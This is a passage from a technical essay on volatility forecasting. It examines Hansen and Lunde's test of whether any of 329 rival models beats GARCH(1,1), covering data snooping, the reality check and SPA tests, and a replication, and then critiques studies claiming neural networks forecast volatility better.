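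$$\sigma_{t+1}^{\delta} = \omega + \alpha\,(|r_t| - \gamma r_t)^{\delta} + \beta \sigma_t^{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0$, this is GARCH(1,1). With $\gamma = 0.3$, a fall counts as 1.3 times its actual size and a rise as 0.7 times. NGARCH is the same model with $\gamma = 0$, so it has a flexible power but no leverage effect.

For the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, Hansen and Lunde fitted the models to 1,254 daily returns from October 1987 to September 1992 and forecast the next 260 weekdays, the same days that Andersen and Bollerslev had used. For IBM shares, they fitted the models to 2,378 daily returns from January 1990 to May 1999 and forecast the 254 trading days from June 1999 to May 2000. They estimated each model's parameters only once, so the weights on past returns stayed fixed all year, although the forecasts changed every day as new returns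 came in.

For IBM, Hansen and Lunde fitted a smooth curve to each day's quotes and used it to calculate five-minute returns. To account for the hours when the market was closed, they multiplied realized variance by 4.49, which made its average equal to that of the squared daily returns. Scaling by the length of the trading day would have given a factor of 3.7. The difference might mean that prices moved a lot overnight, or that the curve smoothed away some real movement during the day. Hansen and Lunde argue that the adjustment treats all models alike because it doesn't depend on their forecasts. That is mostly true, but the factor is based on an average of 254 squared returns, which has a standard error of at least 9% even if returns are normal and volatility is constant. If the factor was too high, it favored models that overestimated volatility.

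The working paper uses seven loss functions. Only two, MSE and QLIKE, are robust to noise in the volatility proxy. The other five are squared errors on standard deviations and on logarithms, squared percentage errors, and absolute errors on variances and on standard deviations.

### Luck and the best of 329 rivals

If GARCH(1,1) had only one rival, the Diebold–Mariano test would be enough. Let $d_{k,t}$ be GARCH(1,1)'s loss on day $t$ minus the loss of rival $k$, so that a positive number means the rival did better. Over $n$ days, the statistic is

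$$DM_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k}{\hat\omega_k}$$

where $\bar d_k$ is the average difference and $\hat\omega_k^2$ is its long-run variance. The long-run variance allows for correlation between the differences on neighboring days, which is common because volatility clusters.

On the IBM data, GARCH(1,1) had an MSE of 25.2, and the best of its 329 rivals had 22.2, or 12% less. If Hansen and Lunde had picked this rival in advance and tested only it, the p-value would have been 0.044 (a Diebold–Mariano statistic of about 1.7), which is significant at the 5% level. But they identified this rival only after comparing all 329.

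If all 329 rivals were exactly as accurate as GARCH(1,1) and their results were independent, about 16 would still appear significantly better at the 5% level by luck. The largest Diebold–Mariano statistic would typically be about 2.9, which would give a p-value of 0.002 if only one rival had been tested. This problem is called data snooping. A simple correction would divide the 5% threshold by 329, requiring a p-value below 0.00015, but this is far too strict here because the rivals' results are not independent. For example, a GJR model with a zero average return and one with a constant average return make almost the same forecasts, so the second adds hardly any chance of a lucky win. The right correction depends on how closely the rivals' results move together, which has to be estimated from the data.

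Data snooping can also happen across a whole literature. People who invent a volatility model tend to publish it if it does well on their data, so published models are already selected for success. Hansen and Lunde tried to limit this by including as many models as they could, even Aug-GARCH, which as far as they knew nobody had used in published work. The test can show how well the luckiest model would do only if the sample includes the failures too. Likewise, if someone trains 50 neural networks and reports only the best, the test needs to include all 50.

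### The reality check and the SPA test

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best rival's advantage is larger than luck would produce. It uses a bootstrap, which creates artificial histories by resampling the real one:

1. Calculate each rival's average gain over the benchmark, $\bar d_k$, and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial history of $n$ days. Start on a random day, and after each day either continue to the next one or, with a small fixed probability, jump to another random day. The runs of consecutive days preserve the clustering, and using the same days for all rivals preserves the correlation between them.
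3. Calculate each rival's average gain in the artificial history and subtract its real average gain, so that any advantage left over is luck. Note the largest.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest gain exceeds the real one.

Step 3 treats every rival as if it were truly as good as the benchmark, even those that are much worse. Poor models often have highly variable losses, so in some artificial histories they show a huge gain by chance. Adding them to the comparison therefore makes it harder to show that a good model beats the benchmark.

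Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, or SPA test, makes two changes. It leaves clearly worse rivals at their real, negative average instead of moving them up to zero. In the version Hansen and Lunde used in 2001, "clearly worse" meant worse by roughly one standard error with 254 days of data. The final version also divides each gain by its standard error before looking for the largest:

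$$T^{SPA} = \max_k \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k}{\hat\omega_k}$$

For example, suppose rival A beats the benchmark by 0.3 on average, with a standard error of 0.1, while an independent rival B loses to it by 2, with a standard error of 1. Tested alone, A would have a p-value of 0.001. White's test treats B as equal to the benchmark on average, so B exceeds 0.3 by luck in 38% of the artificial histories, and the p-value rises to about 0.38. If B's average stays at −2, B exceeds 0.3 only about 1% of the time, and the p-value is 0.012. Dividing by the standard errors as well brings the p-value back to about 0.001, because B would then have to beat the benchmark by three of its own standard errors.

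### How the result for IBM changed

The 2001 tests used Hansen's treatment of poor models but did not yet divide by the standard errors. With GARCH(1,1) as the benchmark, Hansen and Lunde reported these p-values:

| Loss function | Mark, Hansen's 2001 test | IBM, best rival tested alone | IBM, Hansen's 2001 test | IBM, reality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.833 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.142 |
| QLIKE | 0.597 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.387 |
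| Squared error on standard deviations | 0.730 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.301 |
| Squared percentage error | 0.529 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.366 |
| Squared error on logarithms | 0.633 | 0.017 | 0.356 | 0.637 |
| Absolute error on variances | 0.572 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Absolute error on standard deviations | 0.720 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.165 |

For the mark, there is no sign of a better model. The lowest MSE was only 4% below GARCH(1,1)'s, about what one would expect by chance from the best of 329 alternatives. For IBM, the best alternative looks significantly better under all seven loss functions when tested alone, but only under squared percentage error after correcting for the number of models compared. That loss function is not robust and favors forecasts that are too high. Hansen and Lunde concluded that there was not much evidence against GARCH(1,1), but noted that several of the IBM p-values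 were close to 0.10.

In the published article, *A forecast comparison of volatility models* (2005), Hansen and Lunde reached a much firmer conclusion about IBM, calling GARCH(1,1) "clearly inferior" to models that allow for a leverage effect. For the mark, they again found no evidence against GARCH(1,1). They also concluded that the reality check had too little power to tell good models from bad ones in their data.

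The change most likely came from dividing by standard errors. Without that division, one erratic model can hide another model's small but reliable advantage, as in the example above, and many of the working paper's 330 models were erratic. Under MSE, the worst model's loss was 23% higher than GARCH(1,1)'s for IBM and 73% higher for the mark. Hansen and Lunde also built new estimates of IBM's realized variance, which may have contributed, but the IBM forecasts in the article's data archive cover the same 254 days as the working paper.

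Hansen and Lunde found essentially nothing that beat GARCH(1,1) for exchange rates, but some formulas from the 1990s beat it for shares. The 2005 article is often remembered as answering "no" to the question in its subtitle, "Does anything beat a GARCH(1,1)?", which makes GARCH(1,1) look like a harder test for a neural network than it is. A network that beats GARCH(1,1) on share returns has only done what those older formulas could already do.

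### The 2026 replication

Hansen and Lunde archived their data, so others can rerun the tests. Gabriel Cabrera's forecastdom, a software package for comparing forecasts, includes the IBM data, with all 330 sets of forecasts and eight proxies for each day's variance. forecastdom's *Replicating Hansen & Lunde (2005)* scores the forecasts by squared error and runs the package's SPA test with 5,000 artificial histories for each proxy.

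| Proxy for IBM's daily variance | Rivals with lower loss than GARCH(1,1), out of 329 | SPA p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 257 | 0.798 |
| Five-minute prices, interpolated | 187 | 0.073 |
| Five-minute prices, last recorded | 187 | 0.068 |
| Three-minute prices from a smooth curve | 186 | 0.076 |
| Two-minute prices from a smooth curve | 187 | 0.034 |
| Fourier method | 195 | 0.051 |
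| One-minute prices, interpolated | 189 | 0.020 |
| One-minute prices, last recorded | 189 | 0.021 |

With five-minute data, 187 of the 329 other models had a lower loss than GARCH(1,1), which ranked slightly below the middle. This agrees with the 2001 rankings, in which it beat 43.5% of the models under the same loss. With squared returns, 257 models had a lower loss, but the p-value is 0.80 because the proxy is so noisy that almost any difference could be due to chance. The p-value falls as the measurement improves.

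The p-value falls from 0.07 with five-minute prices to 0.02 with one-minute prices. This crosses the 5% threshold, but both values are moderate evidence against GARCH(1,1). One-minute prices also contain more trading noise, so the lower p-value is not necessarily more reliable. Choosing among the eight proxies after seeing the results would also be a form of data snooping.

Forecastdom's documentation presents the p-value of 0.07 with five-minute data as Hansen and Lunde's main finding that nothing significantly beats GARCH(1,1). That was roughly their conclusion in 2001, but in 2005 they concluded the opposite about IBM. One possible reason is that the replication covers only squared error, while Hansen and Lunde used several losses. The choice of proxy explains less, since the curve-based three-minute series gives almost the same p-value as the five-minute ones.

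The test statistic looks like a more important reason. Cabrera (2026), in *Tools for (Un)Conditional Forecast Dominance*, defines it in the standard way, as the largest average gain divided by its standard error, but reports a value of 40.5 for five-minute data. A gain of 40 standard errors would have a p-value of practically zero, not 0.07, and the working paper's figures imply a ratio of only about 1.7 for the rival with the lowest squared error. In the replication, the best rival's average gain is 3.12, and multiplying this by $\sqrt{254}$ without dividing by a standard error gives about 50. The package's statistic is much closer to 50 than to 1.7, so the package may not standardize the gains as defined. If so, the 0.07 should be compared with the 0.098 in the 2001 working paper and is not a proper check on the 2005 result. This is a guess from the printed numbers, and only the package's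 code could confirm it.

### Which models did better for IBM

The replication identifies its ten best rivals only by column number. If the columns follow the order of the tables in the working paper, as GARCH(1,1)'s position in column 57 suggests, the best is A-PARCH with two lags of each kind, t-distributed shocks and a zero average return. This model also had the lowest MSE in 2001. The next six are threshold GARCH and EGARCH models with the same lags and shock distribution. The threshold model resembles GJR but uses standard deviations instead of variances. All seven allow for a leverage effect, which supports the 2005 conclusion.

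But the leverage effect is probably not the whole explanation. Each model's score in the 2001 rankings is the percentage of models it beat, so 100 is the best score. All the models in this table except the last have one lag of each kind, a constant average return and normally distributed shocks.

| Model | Leverage effect | Mark, MSE | Mark, QLIKE | IBM, MSE | IBM, QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
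| GARCH | no | 84.8 | 97.3 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| GJR | yes | 77.5 | 94.5 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Taylor–Schwert | no | 45.0 | 59.9 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| NGARCH | no | 76.6 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Threshold GARCH | yes | 24.9 | 35.0 | 70.2 | 66.3 |
| EGARCH | yes | 36.8 | 38.9 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| A-PARCH | yes | 41.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 |
| A-PARCH, two lags, t-distributed shocks, zero mean | yes | 25.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

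GJR, which adds a leverage effect to GARCH(1,1), did worse than GARCH(1,1) for IBM under both robust losses. Taylor–Schwert and NGARCH have no leverage effect and did much better. Like the threshold and A-PARCH models, they need not use squared returns, so they can react less strongly to a very large move. For IBM in that year, a milder reaction seems to have helped at least as much as distinguishing falls from rises. These are only rankings, and the differences between neighboring models may well be luck, but they are a reason not to assume that GJR is always the strongest simple benchmark for a share. A network might beat both GARCH(1,1) and GJR merely by reacting less to extreme returns, which a three-parameter formula can also do.

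The table also shows that the rankings differed widely between the two assets. The best model for IBM was in the bottom third for the mark under both losses. Small changes to a model could also greatly lower its ranking. For the mark, an EGARCH model with normal shocks, a zero average return, one lag of the return and two of the variance beat 99.7% of the models under MSE. With a second lag of the return added, it beat only 11.6%. Hansen and Lunde think the larger model had probably overfitted the five years of data used to estimate it. If one extra lag can cause overfitting, the risk is much greater for a neural network.

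The rankings depended as much on the loss function as on the asset. In V-GARCH, the variance responds to the return divided by its forecast volatility. A version with normal shocks and an average return that depends on the variance ranked first of all the models for IBM under absolute error on variances. Under MSE and QLIKE, the same version beat fewer than 9% of the models. It may have ranked first only because absolute error rewards forecasts that are too low.

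### What a failure to reject means

A p-value above 5% in these tests means that the best rival's advantage could plausibly be luck. It does not mean that GARCH(1,1) is the best model, or even as good as the others. For the mark, a model that forecasts the logarithm of volatility, with two lags of each kind, had the lowest MSE. If Hansen and Lunde had used that model as the benchmark, the MSE test could not have rejected it either, because no rival had a lower MSE.

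The strength of this result depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Hansen and Lunde checked the power by using ARCH(1) as the benchmark. ARCH(1) uses only the latest return, so it should lose easily, and it mostly did. Under QLIKE, the p-values were 0.020 for the mark and 0.0005 for IBM, which they took as a sign that the test had some power. But under MSE, the p-value for the mark was 0.099, even though the best model's loss was 40% lower than ARCH(1)'s. Since the test can miss a 40% improvement, it cannot rule out a 10% improvement over GARCH(1,1).

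A rough calculation for IBM gives a similar result. The figures for the best rival imply that the standard error of its improvement in MSE was about 1.8, or 7% of GARCH(1,1)'s MSE. Even a single rival chosen in advance would have needed an MSE about 12% lower than GARCH(1,1)'s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With the same standard error, a rival that was truly 5% better would need more than five years of forecasts to have a 50% chance of being detected. Rivals that resemble GARCH(1,1) more closely would have smaller standard errors, but their improvements would probably be smaller too.

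Estimation error is another reason a better formula may not win. Many of the rivals contain GARCH(1,1) as a special case, and errors in estimating their extra parameters make their forecasts worse. A leverage effect can be real and still be too small for estimating it from a few years of data to improve forecasts. Comparing forecasts made with estimated parameters is the right test for someone who needs forecasts, because they also have to estimate the parameters, but it is too strict for someone who wants to know whether the effect exists. The Clark–West test, also in Cabrera's package, adjusts for this estimation error by adding back the average squared difference between the two forecasts.

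Averages can also hide differences between calm and turbulent markets. A rival might forecast better in crises and slightly worse on other days, and a risk manager might prefer it even if both models had the same average accuracy. Cabrera includes a newer test, by Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg, of whether a benchmark is at least as accurate as its rivals in every state of the market. These states can be defined, for instance, by the level of the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility derived from option prices.

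### The model confidence set

The SPA test requires a choice of benchmark. Hansen, Lunde and James Nason removed this requirement with the model confidence set (MCS), published in 2011. The procedure starts by testing whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the model with the worst standardized loss and tests the rest again. It stops when it can no longer reject equal accuracy. In large samples, the remaining models include the best one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

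The model confidence set is large when the data are noisy and small when they are informative. If 200 of 330 models remain, the data are too weak to separate them, so being in the set is weak evidence that a model forecasts well. Many later papers on neural networks report that the network was in the set, but if the simple benchmark was also in it, the researchers have not shown that either one is better.

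### How far the results reach

Hansen and Lunde tested two assets for one year each, and one share in one year cannot represent shares in general. They suggested that share indices or bonds might give different results, and that averaging several models' forecasts, which they did not test, might do better than any single model. They also estimated each model's parameters only once, which may have hurt models whose best parameters change over time, though they treated GARCH(1,1) the same way.

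The largest omission is intraday data. Hansen and Lunde used five-minute prices to score the forecasts but not as an input to any of the models. In the last paragraph of the working paper, they proposed models that include a measure of intraday volatility as an input and said these might forecast better.

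## Neural networks against GARCH when both see only daily returns

A neural network that receives only past daily returns has the same information as the 330 models Hansen and Lunde compared, so it can outperform them only by finding a better formula. Their results for IBM suggest that a formula could improve by reacting more strongly to falls than to rises and less strongly to extreme returns. Formulas with one or two extra parameters already do both, so a network is useful only if it finds other improvements or captures these two more reliably.

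### Networks built around the GARCH equation

Donaldson and Kamstra (1997), in *An artificial neural network-GARCH model for international stock return volatility*, kept the GARCH equation and added a small network to it. Teräsvirta (2011), in *Nonlinear models for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, presents their model without its leverage term. With one lag of each kind, it reads:

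$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta h_t + \sum_{j=1}^{s} \phi_j G_j$$

Each unit $G_j$ equals $1/(1+e^{x_j})$, where $x_j$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of recent returns and their powers. A unit lies between 0 and 1, so one with $\phi_j = 0.5$ can add at most 0.5 to the variance, whereas the $\alpha$ term grows without limit as the size of the latest return increases.

Estimating all these weights at once was difficult, so Donaldson and Kamstra drew the weights inside the units at random, five times, and estimated only the other parameters. They repeated this for many versions of the model. The two lag lengths, the number of units, the number of returns in each unit and the highest power could each range from 0 to 5, which gives up to 7,776 combinations per draw. They then used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, to choose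 a version. Teräsvirta notes that the statistical properties of this procedure are unknown and that the model seems to have had very few applications.

He also describes a weakness of GARCH that a network might fix. Estimates of $\alpha+\beta$ are often too close to one, so forecasts return to normal too slowly after a large shock. *GARCH based artificial neural networks in forecasting conditional variance of stock returns* attributes this high persistence partly to structural changes in the market, and replaces the GARCH equation with a recurrent network to capture a nonlinear relation between past shocks and variance.

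Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From GARCH to Neural Network for Volatility Forecast*, showed that GARCH(1,1) is a very simple recurrent network. An ordinary recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and applies a nonlinear function at each step. If the list has only one number, $h_t$, and the network has no nonlinear function or output layer, it reduces to the GARCH equation with its three weights. GJR is the same network with the sign of the return as an extra input. Long-memory GARCH, in which the influence of old shocks fades more slowly, becomes a convolution when it is cut off after a fixed number of days, with one list of weights sliding along the series of squared returns.

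Zhao and colleagues fitted each formula twice, once with standard econometric software and once as a network with a neural network optimizer. For GARCH(1,1), the network version's MSE was 13% higher on the S&P 500 and 16% higher on the Dow Jones index, although the two versions should have produced almost identical forecasts. A gap of that size between two models in this test may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the formula.

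They then combined the two kinds of model in a GARCH-LSTM:

$$h_{t+1} = k_{t+1}\,(1 + w \tanh c_{t+1})$$

Here $k_{t+1}$ is the forecast from a GARCH-type formula, GJR in the main test, and $c_{t+1}$ is the memory of an LSTM. The model is plain GJR when $w = 0$, and when $w = 0.3$ the LSTM can raise or lower the GJR forecast by up to 30%. The design suits scarce data because the network starts from a reasonable forecast and only has to learn when to adjust it.

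*Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (November 2026) uses the network for a different part of the formula, learning from the data how a return affects the next variance. In a score-driven model, this effect depends on the assumed distribution of shocks. Under a normal distribution the squared return drives the update, as in GARCH, while under a fat-tailed one extreme returns count for less. The neural versions gave the best predictive likelihood in seven markets. But predictive likelihood measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution, so a model can score higher by describing the tails better without forecasting the variance any better.

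### An iterated neural estimator

The most thorough recent attempt to replace the GARCH equation altogether comes from Deng, Shen and Chan (2026), in *Nonparametric GARCH*. They assume only that tomorrow's variance is some smooth function of recent returns and recent variances, and they let a network find the function. The difficulty is that nobody observes the recent variances. Their algorithm alternates between the two unknowns:

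1. Set the variance to the same constant on every day.
2. Train a network to predict each day's squared return from the preceding returns and the current estimates of the preceding variances.
3. Replace the variance estimates with the network's predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates change by less than 2%, or for at most eight rounds in the simulations.

Step 2 works because the squared return equals the variance on average, so training a network to minimize squared error moves its forecasts toward the variance. The repetition works because errors shrink from one day to the next. If yesterday's variance estimate is wrong by 1, GARCH(1,1) carries an error of only $\beta$, which is less than 1, into today's estimate.

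With $\beta$ close to one, however, the errors shrink slowly. If the network has one lag of each kind, the estimates after eight rounds use only the last eight returns. In a GARCH(1,1) model with $\beta = 0.93$, older returns carry $0.93^8$, or 56%, of the total weight. Adding lags lets the network use older returns, but eight rounds look better suited to markets where shocks fade quickly. In Deng and colleagues' linear simulated market, the effect of a shock halves in about seven days, compared with 34 days in the earlier GARCH(1,1) example.

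They also proved how fast the squared error of the estimated variances falls with the number of days, $T$. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

$$T^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the true function and $d$ is the number of past returns and variances that matter. They proved that no method can do better in the worst case when $s$ is at least 1. For $s = 2$ and two inputs, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. With ten inputs it takes 11 times as much, while a researcher who knows the right formula and only has to estimate its parameters needs twice as much. The proof assumes shocks without fat tails and a variance with an upper limit. Share returns violate the first assumption, and even GARCH(1,1) violates the second.

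The simulations show how much the amount of data matters. Deng and colleagues simulated three markets that follow GARCH, GJR and EGARCH with two lags, and five with more complicated rules, such as a reaction that depends on the pattern of positive and negative returns over several days. In the first three, the matching formula easily beat the network. With 8,000 days of data from the GARCH market, the network's squared error was 20 times that of GARCH. The table gives the median squared error of the variance forecasts, multiplied by 100, in the five complicated markets.

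| Market | GARCH, 2,000 days | EGARCH, 2,000 days | Network, 2,000 days | GARCH, 8,000 days | EGARCH, 8,000 days | Network, 8,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8.55 | 4.15 | 7.07 | 8.04 | 3.28 | 2.92 |
| E | 9.65 | 6.29 | 5.63 | 8.93 | 4.86 | 2.14 |
| F | 12.90 | 12.04 | 10.86 | 12.09 | 10.84 | 5.13 |
| G | 10.94 | 5.30 | 6.60 | 10.36 | 4.65 | 2.31 |
| H | 4.24 | 4.31 | 6.45 | 3.77 | 3.47 | 2.21 |

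With 8,000 days of data (about 32 years), the network had the lowest squared error in all five markets, although EGARCH still had a lower QLIKE in D and G. With 2,000 days, the network lost to EGARCH in three of the five, even though Deng and colleagues designed these markets to be too complicated for the standard formulas. GARCH hardly improved with more data because its main problem in these markets was the wrong formula, not imprecise estimates.

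In three further markets, the rules changed gradually, and giving recent days more weight in training improved the network in all three. Deng and colleagues did not weight the data for the GARCH-type models in the same way, so part of the network's advantage in these markets may come from the weighting.

### The test on eight shares

To choose eight S&P 100 shares for the test on real data, Deng and colleagues fitted GARCH, GJR and EGARCH models to each eligible share's returns up to the end of 2021. For each share, they selected the best model by BIC and divided the returns by its volatility estimates. If the model had captured all the structure in the returns, these scaled returns would be independent from day to day. The BDS test (named after the economists Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman) checks this by counting how often one pair of consecutive days resembles another and comparing the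 count with the number expected under independence. Deng and colleagues kept the eight shares with the largest test statistics among those with enough intraday data.

These are the shares for which the GARCH-type models had left the most structure unexplained. The selection was fair because it used no data from the test period, and it is a sensible way to find out whether networks can exploit such structure at all. But the result is weak evidence about the average share, for which the network's advantage is probably smaller.

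Deng and colleagues fitted all the models to 2,011 daily returns from 2016 to 2023 and forecast the 502 trading days of 2024 and 2025. They scored the forecasts against realized variance, which they calculated from five-minute returns plus the squared overnight return. Their version of QLIKE is $\ln h + s/h$, so only differences between models are meaningful. The table covers seven of the shares. The recency-weighted network gives recent days more weight in training.

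| Share | GARCH | EGARCH | GJR | Iterated network | Recency-weighted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 2.26 | 2.22 | 2.24 | 2.27 | 2.30 |
| Union Pacific | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Nike | 2.95 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| NextEra Energy | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Target | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 2.64 | 2.69 |
| Starbucks | 2.71 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.57 |
| Kraft Heinz | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

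On the eighth share, IBM, EGARCH scored 2.24, against 2.38 for an LSTM and 2.48 for the recency-weighted network. The LSTM had the best score on 3M, at 2.19. Over all eight shares, the iterated network had the lowest average QLIKE, and the recency-weighted version had the lowest average MSE, 7% below GARCH's. The recency-weighted version's average QLIKE, 2.28, was practically the same as EGARCH's.

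Nearly all of the iterated network's advantage in QLIKE comes from Nike, Target and Starbucks, where it beat GARCH by about 0.16, a large gap equal to the loss from a forecast that is 40% too low. The same three shares account for 90% of GARCH's total MSE. A single unforeseen move of about 23% would be enough to produce Nike's MSE of 597. Shares sometimes move that much after companies publish results, and none of these models has information about when that will happen.

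A jump like this also makes GARCH's forecasts too high for weeks afterward. In the earlier example, with $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.93$ and a normal daily volatility of 1%, a 20% fall raises the next day's volatility forecast to 4.6%. Even if the share immediately goes back to normal, GARCH still forecasts 3.3% ten trading days later. Over a test of 502 days, this one episode adds about 0.09 to GARCH's average QLIKE, more than half of the network's advantage on the three shares. EGARCH can react even more strongly, which may be why its MSE for Target was 5,549, against 567 for GARCH and 510 for the network.

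So the network may have won mainly by reacting less to extreme returns. Deng and colleagues did not include older formulas that also do this, such as Taylor–Schwert and A-PARCH, which did well on IBM in Hansen and Lunde's comparison. They also give no p-values for the differences on these eight shares. The result is decent evidence that a network can beat GARCH(1,1), GJR and EGARCH on some shares, but a simple formula might have done the same.

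In a second experiment on the same shares, Deng and colleagues changed what the models learned to predict. The inputs were still past daily returns and variance estimates, but the training target was either the squared return or realized variance. The average QLIKE on 155 days in 2026 was:

| Method | Trained on squared returns | Trained on realized variance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 2.724 | 2.611 |
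| Iterated network | 2.761 | 2.602 |
| Recency-weighted network | 2.812 | 2.582 |
| LSTM | 2.697 | 2.625 |

Training on realized variance lowered both QLIKE and MSE for every method. It also lowered both when the models received information from option prices, except that the MSE of kernel regression rose by about 1% with the largest set of inputs. Squared returns are a very noisy target, and the noise harms flexible models more than GARCH. The improvement for the two iterated networks, 0.16 and 0.23, is at least as large as the gap between network and GARCH on Nike, Target and Starbucks. However, a network trained this way has a data advantage over a GARCH model fitted to daily returns, even if both have the same inputs. If the network forecasts better, the training data may be the reason.

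### Targets that overlap

Many studies report much larger gains for networks than these. One common reason is that they use a rolling volatility as the target, typically over the last 21 trading days, or about a month:

$$V_t = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{i=0}^{20} r_{t-i}^2$$

Suppose that returns are independent and have constant variance, so that there is nothing to forecast. $V_t$ and $V_{t-1}$ still share 20 of their 21 squared returns. If each squared return has variance $v$, then

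$$\mathrm{Cov}(V_t, V_{t-1}) = \frac{20v}{21^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(V_t) = \frac{21v}{21^2}$$

and the correlation is 20/21, or 0.952. A regression of today's value on yesterday's has an $R^2$ of $(20/21)^2 = 0.907$, and simply copying yesterday's value explains almost as much. A chart of the forecasts against the outcomes would look superb, with the forecast line following every peak one day late.

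The overlap also makes GARCH score badly. Let the true variance be 1 and returns be normal, so that $v = 2$. A perfect variance model forecasts 1 every day, and its MSE against the next rolling value is $2/21 = 0.095$. If we copy yesterday's rolling value instead, the error is only the difference between the squared return that enters the window and the one that leaves it, divided by 21, so the MSE is $4/441 = 0.009$. The copied value therefore has a loss ratio of less than 0.1 against a perfect forecast of the variance. A network that receives past values of $V_t$ can easily learn to copy them, while GARCH forecasts tomorrow's variance rather than the rolling value.

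The researcher can easily repair the comparison by adding the GARCH forecast to the 20 squared returns already known and dividing by 21. In the example this gives an MSE of $2/441$, half that of copying. A more useful test is to forecast the volatility of the next 21 days, none of which the forecaster has seen. Even then, the researcher must leave a gap between the training and test periods, because the last training targets would otherwise contain returns from the test period.

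Zhao and colleagues used a five-day version of such a target, so when they forecast one day ahead, four of the five returns in the window are already known. At a one-week horizon none of them are, which makes those results more informative. The table shows the MSE on the test period, about the last tenth of some ten years of data.

| Asset | GARCH(1,1) | GJR | Long-memory GARCH | GARCH-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
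| S&P 500 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| Dow Jones | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| NASDAQ | 0.390 | 0.346 | 0.332 | 0.309 |
| Euro–dollar | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Gold | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.164 |

GARCH-LSTM beat GARCH(1,1) on all five assets, by 4% to 21%. Its advantage over the best of the three formulas for each asset was 0% to 7%. Those gaps are well within the differences that Zhao and colleagues got from fitting the same formula in two ways. They also compared training losses on the test data and used the one that usually worked best, a fat-tailed likelihood, for GARCH-LSTM. This gave their model a small advantage that a real forecaster would not have had.

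Their results for ordinary networks are clearer. An LSTM without the GARCH formula, trained with that same likelihood, had a higher one-day MSE than GARCH(1,1) on all five assets. When the LSTM was trained on squared error instead, its MSE for the S&P 500 was 0.909, compared with 0.087 under the likelihood and 0.076 for GARCH(1,1). Four transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, also did much worse than GARCH on the S&P 500. But their errors were about the same for tomorrow as for a month ahead, although four-fifths of tomorrow's target was already known. They had apparently not learned to copy the known part, so GARCH's lower error is weak evidence against neural networks.

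### Hybrids and leftover errors

Most hybrids combine GARCH and a network more loosely than GARCH-LSTM does, with the researcher first fitting one or more GARCH-type models and then feeding their forecasts or parameters to the network. Kim and Won (2018), in *Forecasting the volatility of stock price index*, combined an LSTM with several GARCH-type models this way. *The Performance and Error Analysis of LSTM Model Combined with Various GARCH* compares such hybrids on the Korean KOSPI 200 index and reports much better forecasts from those with more than one GARCH-type model than from those with only one.

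That result may have little to do with the network. GARCH and EGARCH forecasts have different errors, so averaging them can cancel some of the error. A hybrid should therefore be compared with a plain average of the same GARCH forecasts or a linear regression on them. If it has only been shown to beat each model separately, the gain may come from combining forecasts, which doesn't require a network.

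Another kind of hybrid trains the network on the errors of a simpler model, so that the network only has to learn what that model misses. Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, tested this on hourly data for three index funds and two shares from 2020 to January 2023. Their simple model was a HAR-style linear regression, and the target was the logarithm of the sum of the last six squared hourly returns. The regression had an average MSE of 0.305. Adding an LSTM trained on its errors raised this by 18%, to 0.359, and the hybrid was worse on all five assets. An LSTM trained directly on the target did best on all five, with an average MSE of 0.265.

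Lian and colleagues conclude that a good first model can leave errors that are smaller but no easier to forecast. That is possible, but their figures point to a different problem. The regression's errors had an average correlation of −0.37 with its errors six hours earlier, probably because of the six-hour window. A large return raises the target when it enters the window and lowers it when it leaves six hours later, and the regression doesn't predict the drop well.

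If errors six hours apart have correlation $\rho$, a linear correction that uses only the earlier error lowers the MSE by a fraction $\rho^2$, here about 14%. That would have brought the regression's MSE down from 0.305 to roughly 0.263, practically the same as the best LSTM's 0.265. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the correlation measured in the test itself. Still, it suggests that the LSTM's whole advantage over the regression could come from learning when old returns leave the window, which has nothing to do with future volatility. It also suggests that the hybrid failed because its LSTM was badly trained, since a single coefficient could have exploited the pattern in the errors. So this experiment doesn't settle whether networks beat simple models or whether training on errors is a bad idea.

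### Other sources of false wins

Several other faults can produce a win for the network, and a single study may have more than one of them.

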